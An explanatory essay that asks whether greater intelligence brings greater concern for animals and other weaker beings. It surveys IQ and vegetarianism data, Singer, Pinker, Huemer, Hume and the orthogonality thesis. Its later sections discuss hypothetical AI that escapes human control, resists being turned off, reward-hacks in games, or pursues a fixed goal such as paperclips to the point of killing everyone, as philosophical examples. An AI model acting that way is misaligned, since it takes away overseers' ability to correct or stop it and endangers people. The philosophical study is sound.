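# Does Greater Intelligence Bring Greater Concern for Weaker Beings?

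## What the question asks and what could answer it

Philosophers, scientists and reformers have long disagreed about whether more intelligent, better educated or more advanced beings treat weaker ones better. The largest body of evidence is how humans treat animals, and it is mixed. People have written laws against cruelty, but they also confine farm animals by the billion. The American Animal Welfare Act, which Congress passed in 1966, regulates the care of animals in laboratories, exhibitions and the pet trade. Its definition of "animal" in the U.S. Code excludes livestock and poultry raised for food and, since 2002, birds, rats and mice bred for research. The excluded animals far outnumber those the law covers. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates, with acknowledged uncertainty, that about 23 billion land animals are on factory farms worldwide at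 any given time.

Three views on this question recur. The first is that reasoning widens moral concern, because a being that thinks clearly comes to see that others' interests also count. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The third is that intelligence mostly gives the strong better ways to get what they already want and better excuses for doing so.

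People who argue over these views often talk past each other, because "intelligence" and "concern" each cover several things that can move separately.

### What "greater intelligence" can mean

Psychologists use "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, and they usually measure it with tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the common factor behind a person's scores is called general cognitive ability, or *g*. *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Gale, Deary and colleagues, 2007) uses data from a British study that followed children born in one week of 1970. At age ten, the children took four tests, which asked them to define words, find similarities between words, recall digits and complete patterns with a missing piece (matrices). Gale and colleagues calculated the weighted combination of the four scores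 that captured the most variation among the children (57%). They then converted the result to the IQ scale by setting the average to 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 15. An IQ is therefore a position relative to other people who took the same tests. A score of 115 is higher than those of roughly five in six of the other children, but it has no obvious meaning for another species, such as dolphins.

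Reflective thinking, the habit of stopping to check one's answers, is different from intelligence. A quick and able person may still go with the first answer that comes to mind. Psychologists measure this habit with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. They also use questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to seek and weigh evidence against one's own view.

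Education, meaning years of schooling or qualifications, correlates with test scores. It also correlates with parents' money, living in a city and the people someone spends time with, so its own influence is hard to isolate.

Finally, a society's knowledge and technology belong to no single person. The manager of a modern pig unit need not be cleverer than a medieval swineherd to house thousands of animals in one building, because other people worked out the ventilation, feed and veterinary drugs. Claims about "advanced" civilisations are usually about this accumulated knowledge, so IQ studies bear on them only indirectly.

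### Concern, conduct and total effect

Concern means giving weight to another being's interests for that being's own sake. It is distinct from how the being is treated, since a farmer who keeps his hens healthy only because sick hens lay fewer eggs treats them well without concern in this sense. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts. Crimston and colleagues (2016) built a questionnaire to measure how widely individuals draw that circle. Their paper, *Moral Expansiveness*, describes the circle's edge as the distinction people make between entities worthy and unworthy of moral consideration. The edge is not always sharp. The online essay *Moral circles* points out that someone may care about the welfare of both humans and animals but care more about the humans.

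Speciesism is giving a being less moral weight because of its species. Someone who worries less about a mussel than about a pig because mussels probably feel nothing is not being speciesist, since the same reason would apply to any creature that probably feels nothing. In psychology, the word also refers to a person's score on a questionnaire about how far they endorse moral distinctions based on species.

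One puzzle in another essay, *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, is whether attitudes or behaviour should decide who is inside the circle. Another is whether the circle belongs to an individual or to a society. The choice between attitudes and behaviour matters a great deal, because what people say about animals, what they do, and what happens to animals as a result may not match.

Stated attitudes are the easiest evidence to collect. In October 2021 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that 52.7% of US adults with an opinion supported a ban on factory farming. Rethink Priorities, in *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, found results of this kind hard to believe because only around 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian. Even questions that sound alike may lead to different conclusions about education. In the Sentience Institute's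 2020 survey of 1,113 adults, people with more education were more favourable to plant-based and cultured meat but no more opposed to animal farming.

Personal conduct looks like firmer evidence, since it costs something. But it can mislead too. In November 2018, 61% of California voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, while cage-free eggs made up only 14% of the eggs that Californians consumed. Hypocrisy is the obvious explanation. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, give a different one. They suppose that a shopper minds every carton of caged eggs that anyone in her area buys, and that each carton bothers her by an amount worth λ dollars. Caged eggs cost *p*₁ and cage-free eggs cost *p*₂, which is more. If she switches on her own, she pays the difference and removes a single carton from the total, so switching is worth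 it to her only if

λ ≥ *p*₂ − *p*₁.

If a ban passes she pays the same difference, but her own carton disappears along with those of the *N* other people who were buying caged eggs. She therefore gains from the ban whenever

λ > (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (1 + *N*).

If cage-free eggs cost a dollar more per carton and there are 999 other buyers, the shopper must value avoiding each carton of caged eggs at a full dollar before she changes what she buys, but at only a little over a tenth of a cent before she favours the ban. On this account, most of the gap between votes and purchases involves no inconsistency, and shopping is a poor measure of how much people care. However, an earlier experiment by Paul and colleagues, which Vukina and colleagues discuss, found no support for this explanation and some support for a simpler one, that many shoppers wrongly believe they already buy cage-free eggs. Votes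 are also an imperfect measure, because one ballot almost never decides the result, so people can vote generously with little chance that their own vote will raise what they pay.

A person's total effect on animals can differ from what their attitude and conduct would suggest. Someone who reads about the climate and replaces beef with chicken cuts the carbon footprint of her dinner by around 80%, according to Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact of meat?* (2024). But a cow yields about 360 kilograms of meat and a chicken about 1.7, so the same quantity of meat takes roughly 200 times as many animals, and the average chicken probably has a much worse life than the average cow. More animals die for her meals than before, even though she is better informed and acting on principle.

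Something similar may have happened to a whole country. In 1999 Britain banned sow stalls, which are close-confinement pens for breeding pigs. *The English pig industry* (House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, 2009) reported that the English herd had shrunk by 40% since the ban and that imports had risen rapidly, particularly from Denmark and the Netherlands. The European Union's ban came into force only in January 2013 (UK government, 2012), so until then British shoppers could still buy pork from the offspring of sows kept in stalls. The British ban benefited the sows it covered, but its effect on all the pigs that Britons ate is much less clear.

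### What the statistics can show

Most of the evidence about people consists of correlations. A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with the other. A correlation of 0.2 between test scores and concern for animals would account for 4% of the differences between people, so many high scorers would still have no interest in animals and many low scorers would be devoted to them. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. About two thirds of people have an IQ within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115.

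When the outcome is a plain yes or no, such as being vegetarian, researchers usually report an odds ratio. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Of the 8,170 people whom Gale and colleagues analysed, 366 said at age 30 that they were vegetarian and 7,804 did not, so the odds were about 0.047. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when a predictor rises by one unit. Here the unit was one standard deviation of childhood IQ, or 15 points, and the odds ratio was 1.38. Starting from the average odds, an IQ 15 points higher corresponds to odds of 0.047 × 1.38, or about 0.065, which is a chance of about 6.1% rather than 4.5%.

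For rare outcomes like this one, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the chances. For common outcomes, it exaggerates that ratio (StatPearls, a medical reference work, 2026). If half the population were already vegetarian, an odds ratio of 1.38 would raise the share only to 58%.

Researchers report such a figure with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in who was sampled. The 95% interval here ran from 1.24 to 1.53. A value of 1 means no difference, so the result would not have been statistically significant if the interval had included 1.

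A bigger sample reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove confounding, which arises when a third factor influences both of the things under study. Well-off parents, for example, might raise a child's test score and also bring the child up among people who worry about where meat comes from. Scores and vegetarianism would then be correlated even if neither influenced the other. Researchers usually address this by adjusting for the third factor, which amounts to comparing people who are alike in that respect. When Gale and colleagues adjusted for the parents' social class, the odds ratio fell only from 1.38 to 1.35. Adjusting for sex raised it to 1.42, presumably because women were much more often vegetarian but had scored slightly lower as children, which had masked part of the association.

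Adjusting for educational and vocational qualifications cut the ratio to 1.16, a drop that is harder to interpret because the data fit two explanations. If able children go on to university and university life turns some of them against meat, education is one of the ways intelligence has its effect, and adjusting for it removes part of what the researchers were looking for. If qualifications mainly reflect a child's home and neighbourhood, the adjustment is right and the smaller figure is more accurate.

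The case of the English pigs is also confounded, so nobody can tell from the 40% fall alone how much of it the law caused. Pig prices slumped worldwide in 1998, classical swine fever broke out in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 and 2007, and feed costs then rose sharply. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee heard about all of these as well as the ban on stalls. The industry put the ban's continuing cost at 6.4 pence per kilo, a figure that animal welfare groups disputed.

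The best protection against confounding is an experiment that assigns people to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance before it begins. Researchers can randomly assign people to a course on animal ethics or a prompt to think carefully, but they can't randomly assign IQ. They can instead measure intelligence in childhood, years before most people choose their own diet. The diet is then unlikely to have influenced the score, though something earlier may still have influenced both.

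### From people to other kinds of mind

Even if research established that higher intelligence makes people kinder to animals, it would still be unclear what to expect of a whale or a machine. Gale and colleagues claimed only that their sample represented British people born around the same time. Nearly everyone in such a study grew up in human company, with human emotions and in a society where some people already objected to eating meat. Because the participants share all this, comparing them cannot show how intelligence would affect a mind without it. Perhaps intelligence helps people act on sympathy they already feel, in which case it might not make a mind without sympathy any kinder.

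A relation that holds within one group can reverse across groups. Larger mammal species tend to live longer than smaller ones, but large dog breeds die younger than small ones. A pattern across countries may also not hold within them. If richer countries have stricter animal welfare laws, it does not follow that the richer people in any of those countries treat animals better.

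## The view that reasoning widens moral concern

The nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that human benevolence at first extends only to the family, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer opened *The Expanding Circle* (1981) with that passage and tried to explain the trend. He argued that moral concern widens because people reason, and reasoning leads them to conclusions they did not set out to reach.

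### Singer's escalator

Singer begins with social animals, among which natural selection favoured those that helped their relatives and returned favours. The ancestors of humans were therefore helping one another long before they could discuss it. Once people could talk, they could call an act wrong instead of just growling at it, and others could ask for their reasons.

Suppose a woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe has gathered, but lets nobody take hers. The others can ask her why the two cases differ. "Because it benefits me" won't persuade them, since any of them could say the same. She needs a reason the whole group could accept, so it can't depend on who she is. A warrior might say that fighting skill earns a larger share. His reason may be self-serving, but it commits him to giving the same share to anyone who fights as well as he does, and to taking less when his skill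 declines.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that leads upward and out of sight. People who cut notches in sticks to keep count did not know that the logic of counting would lead to square roots and prime numbers. He thinks justification works the same way. Someone who admits that "it benefits me" does not justify an action will sooner or later have to ask whether "it benefits my society" justifies it. If her only reason for favouring her society is that it is hers, she is repeating, on a larger scale, the mistake she has already rejected.

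One of Singer's historical examples is a French law under which the state confiscated the property of foreigners who died in France. The revolutionary assembly abolished it in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years France, acting out of self-interest, used the Napoleonic Code to restrict the benefit to citizens of countries that gave the French the same right, but it dropped this restriction in 1819.

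Singer argues for extending moral concern beyond our species in the same way he argues for extending it beyond our nation. If "he is one of us" is no justification when "us" means a race, he sees no reason why it should be one when "us" means *Homo sapiens*. He would include every being that can feel pleasure or pain. On his view, similar interests, above all the interest in avoiding pain, count equally whoever has them. A mouse's life is still not equal in value to a human's, because humans have interests that mice lack, such as education and plans for the future. Singer stops at sentience because, when he tries to imagine being a tree or a mountain, he finds nothing to take into account.

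A critic can, however, reject an earlier step in Singer's argument. The principle that everyone may favour their own kind is impartial in form, since it allows wolves to put wolves first just as it allows humans to put humans first. To exclude such principles, Singer needs a further argument, so he asks what supports them. If a defender says that everyone is better off when people follow the principle, then the real standard is the good of all. If the defender merely prefers it, that preference is weighed with everyone else's. The remaining possibility is that the principle is true whatever anyone wants, and in 1981 Singer thought the idea of such truths too mysterious to accept.

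This is the weakest point in the argument. The critic can reply that equal consideration is just one more preference. Baertschi (2016), in *L'impartialité et le point de vue moral*, agrees with the philosopher Dale Dorsey that impartiality is something like an axiom for Singer. Singer also wrote in the preface to the 2011 edition that he would now be more open to objective truth in ethics, which makes it harder to dismiss a rival principle on the grounds that no such truths exist.

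Singer makes a bolder claim about intelligence itself, that the ability to reason well is essentially the same as the ability to see the case for wider concern. He uses this to explain why natural selection has not eliminated kindness to strangers, which puts the giver at a disadvantage and brings no return. Such kindness survives, he argues, because it comes with reasoning, which is too useful to lose. He even expects rational, social beings in a remote galaxy to develop standards that tend towards impartiality. They must be social because the argument starts with creatures that have to justify themselves to one another.

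### Why consistency can also lower concern

Suppose a woman dotes on her dog, eats pork, and comes to believe that pigs feel as much as dogs do. Consistency requires only that she treat like cases alike, so she can either give up pork or decide that she has been sentimental about the dog.

Singer knows that people can avoid widening their concern. He cites the psychologist Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's conduct. He notes that people can relieve this discomfort by adopting an implausible belief or by losing interest in the subject. A thorough egoist need not feel it, because he can make self-interest his private principle and use moral arguments in public to impress others.

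Singer replies that most people have too much natural sympathy, and too many ties to those around them, to live comfortably as hypocrites. This is plausible, but it means that reasoning widens concern mainly in people who already have some sympathy. He also does not claim that clever people are reliably good. When he was writing, about 94% of Britons gave no blood, and he had no doubt that many of them reasoned at least as well as the donors. He expects reason to have more influence on what a society can defend in public than on what each member does.

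Public argument may explain why people have often resolved moral inconsistency by widening their concern rather than narrowing it. Singer draws on the economist Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of American racism. Myrdal observed that people who argue about morals keep appealing to values that cover all human beings, because every group professes them. White Americans who excluded black Americans from these values therefore had to defend the exclusion against principles they themselves honoured. Lowering everyone's standing would also have removed the inconsistency, but few people would have agreed to lower their own.

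This protection is weaker for animals. Black Americans could join the argument and expose the exception themselves, but pigs depend on humans to do it for them. If those humans lose interest, the inconsistency may go unchallenged, because the animals it harms cannot argue against it.

### Pinker's moral Flynn effect

The psychologist Steven Pinker connected Singer's escalator to test scores. In *A History of Violence*, a lecture given shortly before he published *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker (2011) described a dramatic decline in violence, from war, torture and slavery to the treatment of children and animals. He attributed much of this decline to reason, and wrote of an "escalator of reason" that carried people away from violent impulses.

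His evidence that people have come to reason better is the Flynn effect. The philosopher James Flynn found that IQ scores have risen ever since people began taking the tests. Test designers hide the rise by resetting the average to 100. *We are reasoning better how to avoid violence according to Steven Pinker* (2011), a blog post that quotes Singer's review of the book, says that an average teenager today would score 130 on a test from 1910, higher than about 98% of those who took it then. By the same gap, the average teenager of 1910 would score about 70 today. It is hard to believe that most people then had an intellectual disability, so the gain is probably in something narrower than general ability. Flynn thinks the spread of scientific ways of reasoning played a part.

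Pinker argues that this narrower skill is the one that matters morally. According to a summary in Big Think, he holds that better reasoning lets people detach themselves from their own experience and parochial viewpoint and think in more abstract, universal terms, which leads them away from violence. He calls the result a "moral Flynn effect". Pinker said only that the idea is "not crazy", but Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* defends it outright. The article compares grouping dogs and rabbits as mammals with grouping people of different races together. However, putting beings in the same category doesn't necessarily lead to concern for them, since a person can know that he and a pig are both mammals and still eat pork.

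For Pinker to be right, people must also use the reasoning that raised their test scores on moral questions, and doing so must change how they act. But the two trends could have a common cause. According to IdeaFestival's *Our broad, sober, rational, far-reaching sympathies*, which reports the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's doubts about Pinker's book, Pinker credits formal schooling with the rise in abstract reasoning. Schools also teach morals directly and bring children into contact with people outside their families, and they tend to spread as countries become richer and safer. If teachers tell children that cruelty is wrong while also teaching them to handle abstract categories, test scores and humane norms will rise together even if neither affects the other. The parallel rise therefore can't show whether one caused the other, and classroom trials that randomly assign students to discuss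 the ethics of eating meat offer better evidence.

The timing of the rise in IQ scores is also a problem for this view. Pinker, in *Enlightenment Wars*, says that slavery, imperialism and genocide are as old as civilisation and that people first singled them out as moral blights during the Enlightenment. That was a century or more before anyone took an IQ test, so twentieth-century gains cannot explain how the change began, though they may have sped it up. Industrial farming also spread while scores were rising. A defender can answer that norms about cruelty improved while richer populations bought more meat, since concern for animals can grow even as the total harm to them increases. But anyone who accepts that answer must also ask what else had changed before counting fewer acts of cruelty as proof of greater concern.

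### Huemer's argument from convergence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer uses much of the same history to defend moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. He argues that societies have been converging on liberal values because those values are correct. By liberalism he means recognising the moral equality of persons, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Every country has outlawed slavery.

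Huemer thinks the rival explanations fail. The change was too fast for genetic evolution to explain. Racial segregation was law in parts of the United States until the 1960s, and there is no sign that racists then began having fewer children. Saying that the culture changed only restates what needs explaining. Even if industrial economies had less use for slaves, that does not explain why women gained the vote or why torture stopped being respectable. And if each reform had a separate cause, it would be a coincidence that they all fit one ethical outlook.

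In his own explanation, Huemer treats morality like science. Societies once told very different stories about the Earth's origin, but experts everywhere now agree that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He supposes that reason gives people some access to moral truths, as it does to mathematical ones, but that emotion and custom distort their judgment. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's errors, though they rarely see far beyond its norms. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in 1689 but would not extend it to atheists. Once others had accepted Locke's position, a later generation could start from there and go further.

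Huemer adds that the ability to see through mistaken norms is strongly correlated with intelligence and reflectiveness. He gives no data for this, but it is why he expects reformers to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions. If he is right, any mind with the same rational capacity, perhaps including an artificial one, would have some tendency towards the same values.

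Huemer and Singer reach similar conclusions, although Singer in 1981 rejected the independent moral truths that Huemer relies on. Huemer also has to assume that liberalism is correct, and that people converged on it by discovering the truth rather than by influencing one another. He lists dates of abolition for 49 countries, but these cases are not independent, because countries trade with, conquer and imitate one another.

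Moreover, all the trends Huemer cites concern humans. Favouring one's own species resembles the group loyalties he attributes to evolution and culture, so someone who accepts his account could predict that it will weaken next. Supporting that prediction would require evidence of a comparable trend in attitudes to animals, and the abolition of slavery is not such evidence.

### Beings that have left the circle

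Huemer struggles to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. Gwern Branwen's *The Narrowing Circle* (2019) suggests that people miss the counterexamples because a society that stops caring about some kind of being often stops believing there was any being there to care about. Ancient Greeks and Romans, for example, gave gods a central place in public life. Families fed and honoured their dead, and held land partly on their behalf. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul, and the college has since cut the prayers to two a year.

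An obvious reply is that gods do not exist and the dead feel nothing, so neither has interests to neglect. Branwen accepts that much of the change is in factual beliefs, and quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. Lewis called this an advance in knowledge but not a moral advance, just as a man is not humane for setting no mousetraps if he believes there are no mice in his house. *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a forum commentary on the essay, likewise says that beings drop out of the circle partly because people no longer see them as possible objects of moral regard. For Singer such narrowing is harmless, because his principle covers only beings that can feel. But defenders of the expanding circle must then apply Lewis's rule to their own examples. If people become kinder to fish only because they learn that fish feel pain,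 their knowledge has grown but their values have not changed.

Animals and prisoners are harder to dismiss, since both exist and suffer. Branwen points out that many cultures once held snakes sacred, that medieval courts tried and sometimes acquitted rats and insects, and that modern societies run factory farms. But people who spare a snake because it belongs to a god may be showing concern for the god. Branwen also cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008. The figure is damning, but it does not show that earlier prisoners fared better. Torture is a clearer case of a trend that has reversed. Parts of northern Europe used little torture before Roman rule, much more under Rome, less afterwards, and more again when centralising states revived Roman law, before abandoning it. Moral concern can evidently narrow among people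 who have not become less intelligent.

### Whether safety does the work

Branwen also asks why, if philosophers drive moral progress, so much of it came in the last few centuries when Plato and Aristotle were working on ethics more than two thousand years ago. One possible answer is that societies have become more secure. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, and Branwen suspects this is because no traitor could now put the country in serious danger. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue more generally that moral inclusion depends on favourable social conditions. If they are right, clever people in a frightened society may extend moral concern to fewer beings than they would if they felt safe.

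Huemer considers a version of this idea, in which genes dispose people to liberal values when they are prosperous and secure. He objects that aristocrats were both and still oppressed everyone else, and that humans have lived in rich societies too briefly for such a disposition to evolve. The objection about time works well against a special gene for liberalism in rich societies. The aristocrat example is less convincing, because aristocrats often held their wealth by force and had much to lose from equality.

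Singer can accept that conditions matter. He grants that growing trade and contact between communities, along with reasoning, helped widen the circle of moral concern, and that societies can suppress people who question their customs. Safety might give people the chance to follow an argument that was already available. On this combined account, intelligence contributes, but its effect depends on circumstances, and greater intelligence alone could fail to widen the circle.

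### What the view predicts

If reasoning widens concern, people who reason better should on average care more about animals, even among people with similar upbringings. This concern should be more strongly related to the habit of questioning one's own view than to speed at solving puzzles. Reasoning should also be more strongly related to what people say about animals than to what they eat, because Singer expects older, self-interested desires to prevail in many private choices.

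Experts are a harder test of this view. Ethicists spend their careers looking for inconsistencies, so they should be among Huemer's early reformers. Veterinarians and animal scientists know more than most people about what animals feel, so ignorance is less of an excuse for them. If these groups think about animals much as everyone else does, or if ethicists condemn eating meat but still eat it, the view is doubtful even for the people it should fit best.

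If reasoning widens moral concern, countries with longer schooling and freer public debate should protect animals better, and that protection should eventually cover the animals people profit from as well as their pets. Countries with more schooling also tend to be wealthier and safer, so a simple ranking of countries cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of favourable conditions. Hard times might separate them, because concern that came from a convincing argument should mostly survive a war or a long slump, while concern that came from feeling secure should shrink.

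## The view that intelligence does not fix an agent's goals

Singer's argument works best on people who already have some sympathy for others. On a rival view, reasoning always depends on an existing motive of this kind. An agent can use reasoning to learn what the world is like and how to get what it wants, but reasoning cannot give it something to want. If so, a very intelligent being might care about animals, ignore them or enjoy hurting them, and nobody could tell which from its intelligence alone.

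### Hume on reason and motive

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant, for example, uses arithmetic to add up his accounts only because he wants to pay a debt or go to market. Reasoning about causes and effects shows people how to get or avoid things, but someone indifferent to both a cause and its effect will also be indifferent to the link between them. Hume inferred that reason cannot resist a desire either, because only a contrary desire can do that. He therefore wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

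Hume allowed that a desire can be unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses means that will not work. Someone who longs for a fruit, for example, stops wanting it once they learn that it tastes bad. Hume thought that without such a mistake, no preference is contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

Suppose two cooks boil lobsters alive because they believe lobsters feel nothing. Both then learn that lobsters probably feel pain. Only the one who minds causing pain stops, though both have reasoned equally well from the same evidence.

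Hume also thought that people believe reason moves them because some desires, including benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. In a later work, he wrote that what people commonly call reason is "a general and a calm passion". If so, a woman who says that pure logic made her give up meat may have acted on a sympathy she had all along, and her account of her motives cannot settle whether Hume is right.

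### What the orthogonality thesis says

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), applied a similar idea to artificial minds. His orthogonality thesis, named after lines at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include a machine that is far more intelligent than any human but has only one final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible.

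By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to include having sensible goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his thesis requires only that the man could still be a superb planner.

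Hume's theory supports the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume's theory is false. Even if some beliefs motivate action, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also be so unlike a human that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

A very simple system cannot hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that strongly wants to be unintelligent will not stay intelligent for long. Because of such exceptions, Stuart Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends the narrower claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, provided the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He does not claim that an agent's goals can vary freely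 over time.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that would pursue any reward it was given about as well as anything could. No real computer could run AIXI, but one can imagine it designing a machine that could exist and that pursued the same goal. Anyone who claims that no intelligent agent could have a certain goal must therefore claim that AIXI would fail to design one that did. They must also claim that a human society with a million years and every incentive to build such an agent would fail, and that no training or evolutionary process could produce one. This is very hard to believe for a goal such as producing meat as cheaply as possible whatever the animals feel, since companies already pursue something close to it.

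The argument is persuasive about what could exist, but it relies on Bostrom's sense of intelligence. AIXI cannot revise its reward, so someone who thinks intelligence includes the ability to judge one's own goals will deny that it is the most intelligent agent imaginable.

### Three claims that share a name

The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, but people often use it to support stronger claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the move from saying that unfriendly AI is possible to saying that it is likely or almost certain. The name contributes to this, because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In the essay's small poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose options about what is possible.

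Three claims should be kept separate. Bostrom and Armstrong defend the possibility claim, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal could exist. The correlation claim is that, among the minds likely to exist, the more intelligent ones are no more likely to have good goals. The causal claim is that making a mind more intelligent does not change what it ultimately cares about.

These claims can be true or false separately. If companies trained their most capable AI systems hardest to be kind, capable systems would tend to be kinder even though capability had not made them so. The correlation claim would then be false, but the causal claim could still be true. If intelligence made half of all minds kinder and the other half crueller, it would have a large effect on goals with no overall correlation. The possibility claim could be true in both cases.

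Careful writers state this view in a weaker form. For example, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says only that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The system could still have a strong tendency towards good goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to separating intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and goals are fully independent in living things. However, evolved values need not be kind ones, as when a wolf uses its intelligence to hunt sheep.

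### Whether an intelligent agent would question its goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). The usual argument that AI threatens human survival has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that they are true only in different senses of "intelligence". An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal without reflecting on the goal itself. If the two premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

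Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. To become dangerous, it would have to think about more than the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a system capable of these thoughts could not also realise that stabbing its opponent would hurt her, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. People often have such thoughts. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

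The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), replies that the thesis does not limit what an agent can think. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider this goal but would usually have no motive to change it, because with a different goal it would probably make fewer paperclips. In a summary of the paper, Dung compares the superintelligence to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so the wish itself gives him a reason to keep it. Bostrom made the same point in 2012 and noted some exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goals so that others could trust its promises, or because it already wanted to become compassionate.

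Humans do change their final goals after thinking about them, which is a difficulty for this view. Dung gives two answers. The first is that humans' truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not reason themselves out of. But on that account concern for animals is not a final goal in humans, so reasoning might well change it. His second answer is that humans and machines may differ. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, designers specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Systems trained to play video games have moved endlessly in circles because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether such arbitrary rewards could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need, and he accepts that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI but not in humans.

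The effect of intelligence therefore depends largely on how an agent's goals are arranged. Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Unlike an agent with one precise goal, a farmer who wants to make a living, be a decent man and please his daughter has to decide how much each of these matters, and thinking about it may change how he treats his pigs.

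### Whether knowing a moral truth would motivate

Moral realists such as Huemer have another reason to expect intelligent minds to converge. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are objective, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whether or not its designers want it to. This argument depends heavily on the AI being a genuine moral agent, because a mind could know that cruelty is wrong and still not act on that knowledge.

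To rule this out, the argument needs a further premise, motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines this as the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings at least a minimal motivation to act on it. Dung sets out the full argument, which he attributes to Olle Häggström: if there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if moral judgments motivate, it would be motivated to act on them.

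Philosophers are divided on these premises. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% accepted or leaned towards the opposite view. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

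Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can defeat the motivation. Dung grants the strong version anyway and argues that it still does not help. An amoralist gives excellent ethical advice but is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists accept that such people exist but say they are not making genuine moral judgments. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this conclusion about how to describe the machine would not save anybody.

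A realist can answer that such a machine must lack some moral knowledge, so it is less intelligent than it seems. Bostrom would reply that grasping moral truths may take some ability beyond planning and prediction, and that an agent could lack it while remaining extremely intelligent in his sense. This reply protects the thesis largely through its definition of intelligence. It is still an empirical question whether real minds tend to acquire the two abilities together. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suspects that they do, because learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to others' interests may depend on each other.

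### Aaronson's defence of education

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the possibility claim, granting that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks separating intelligence and goals that far normally takes some effort, and he calls his position the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

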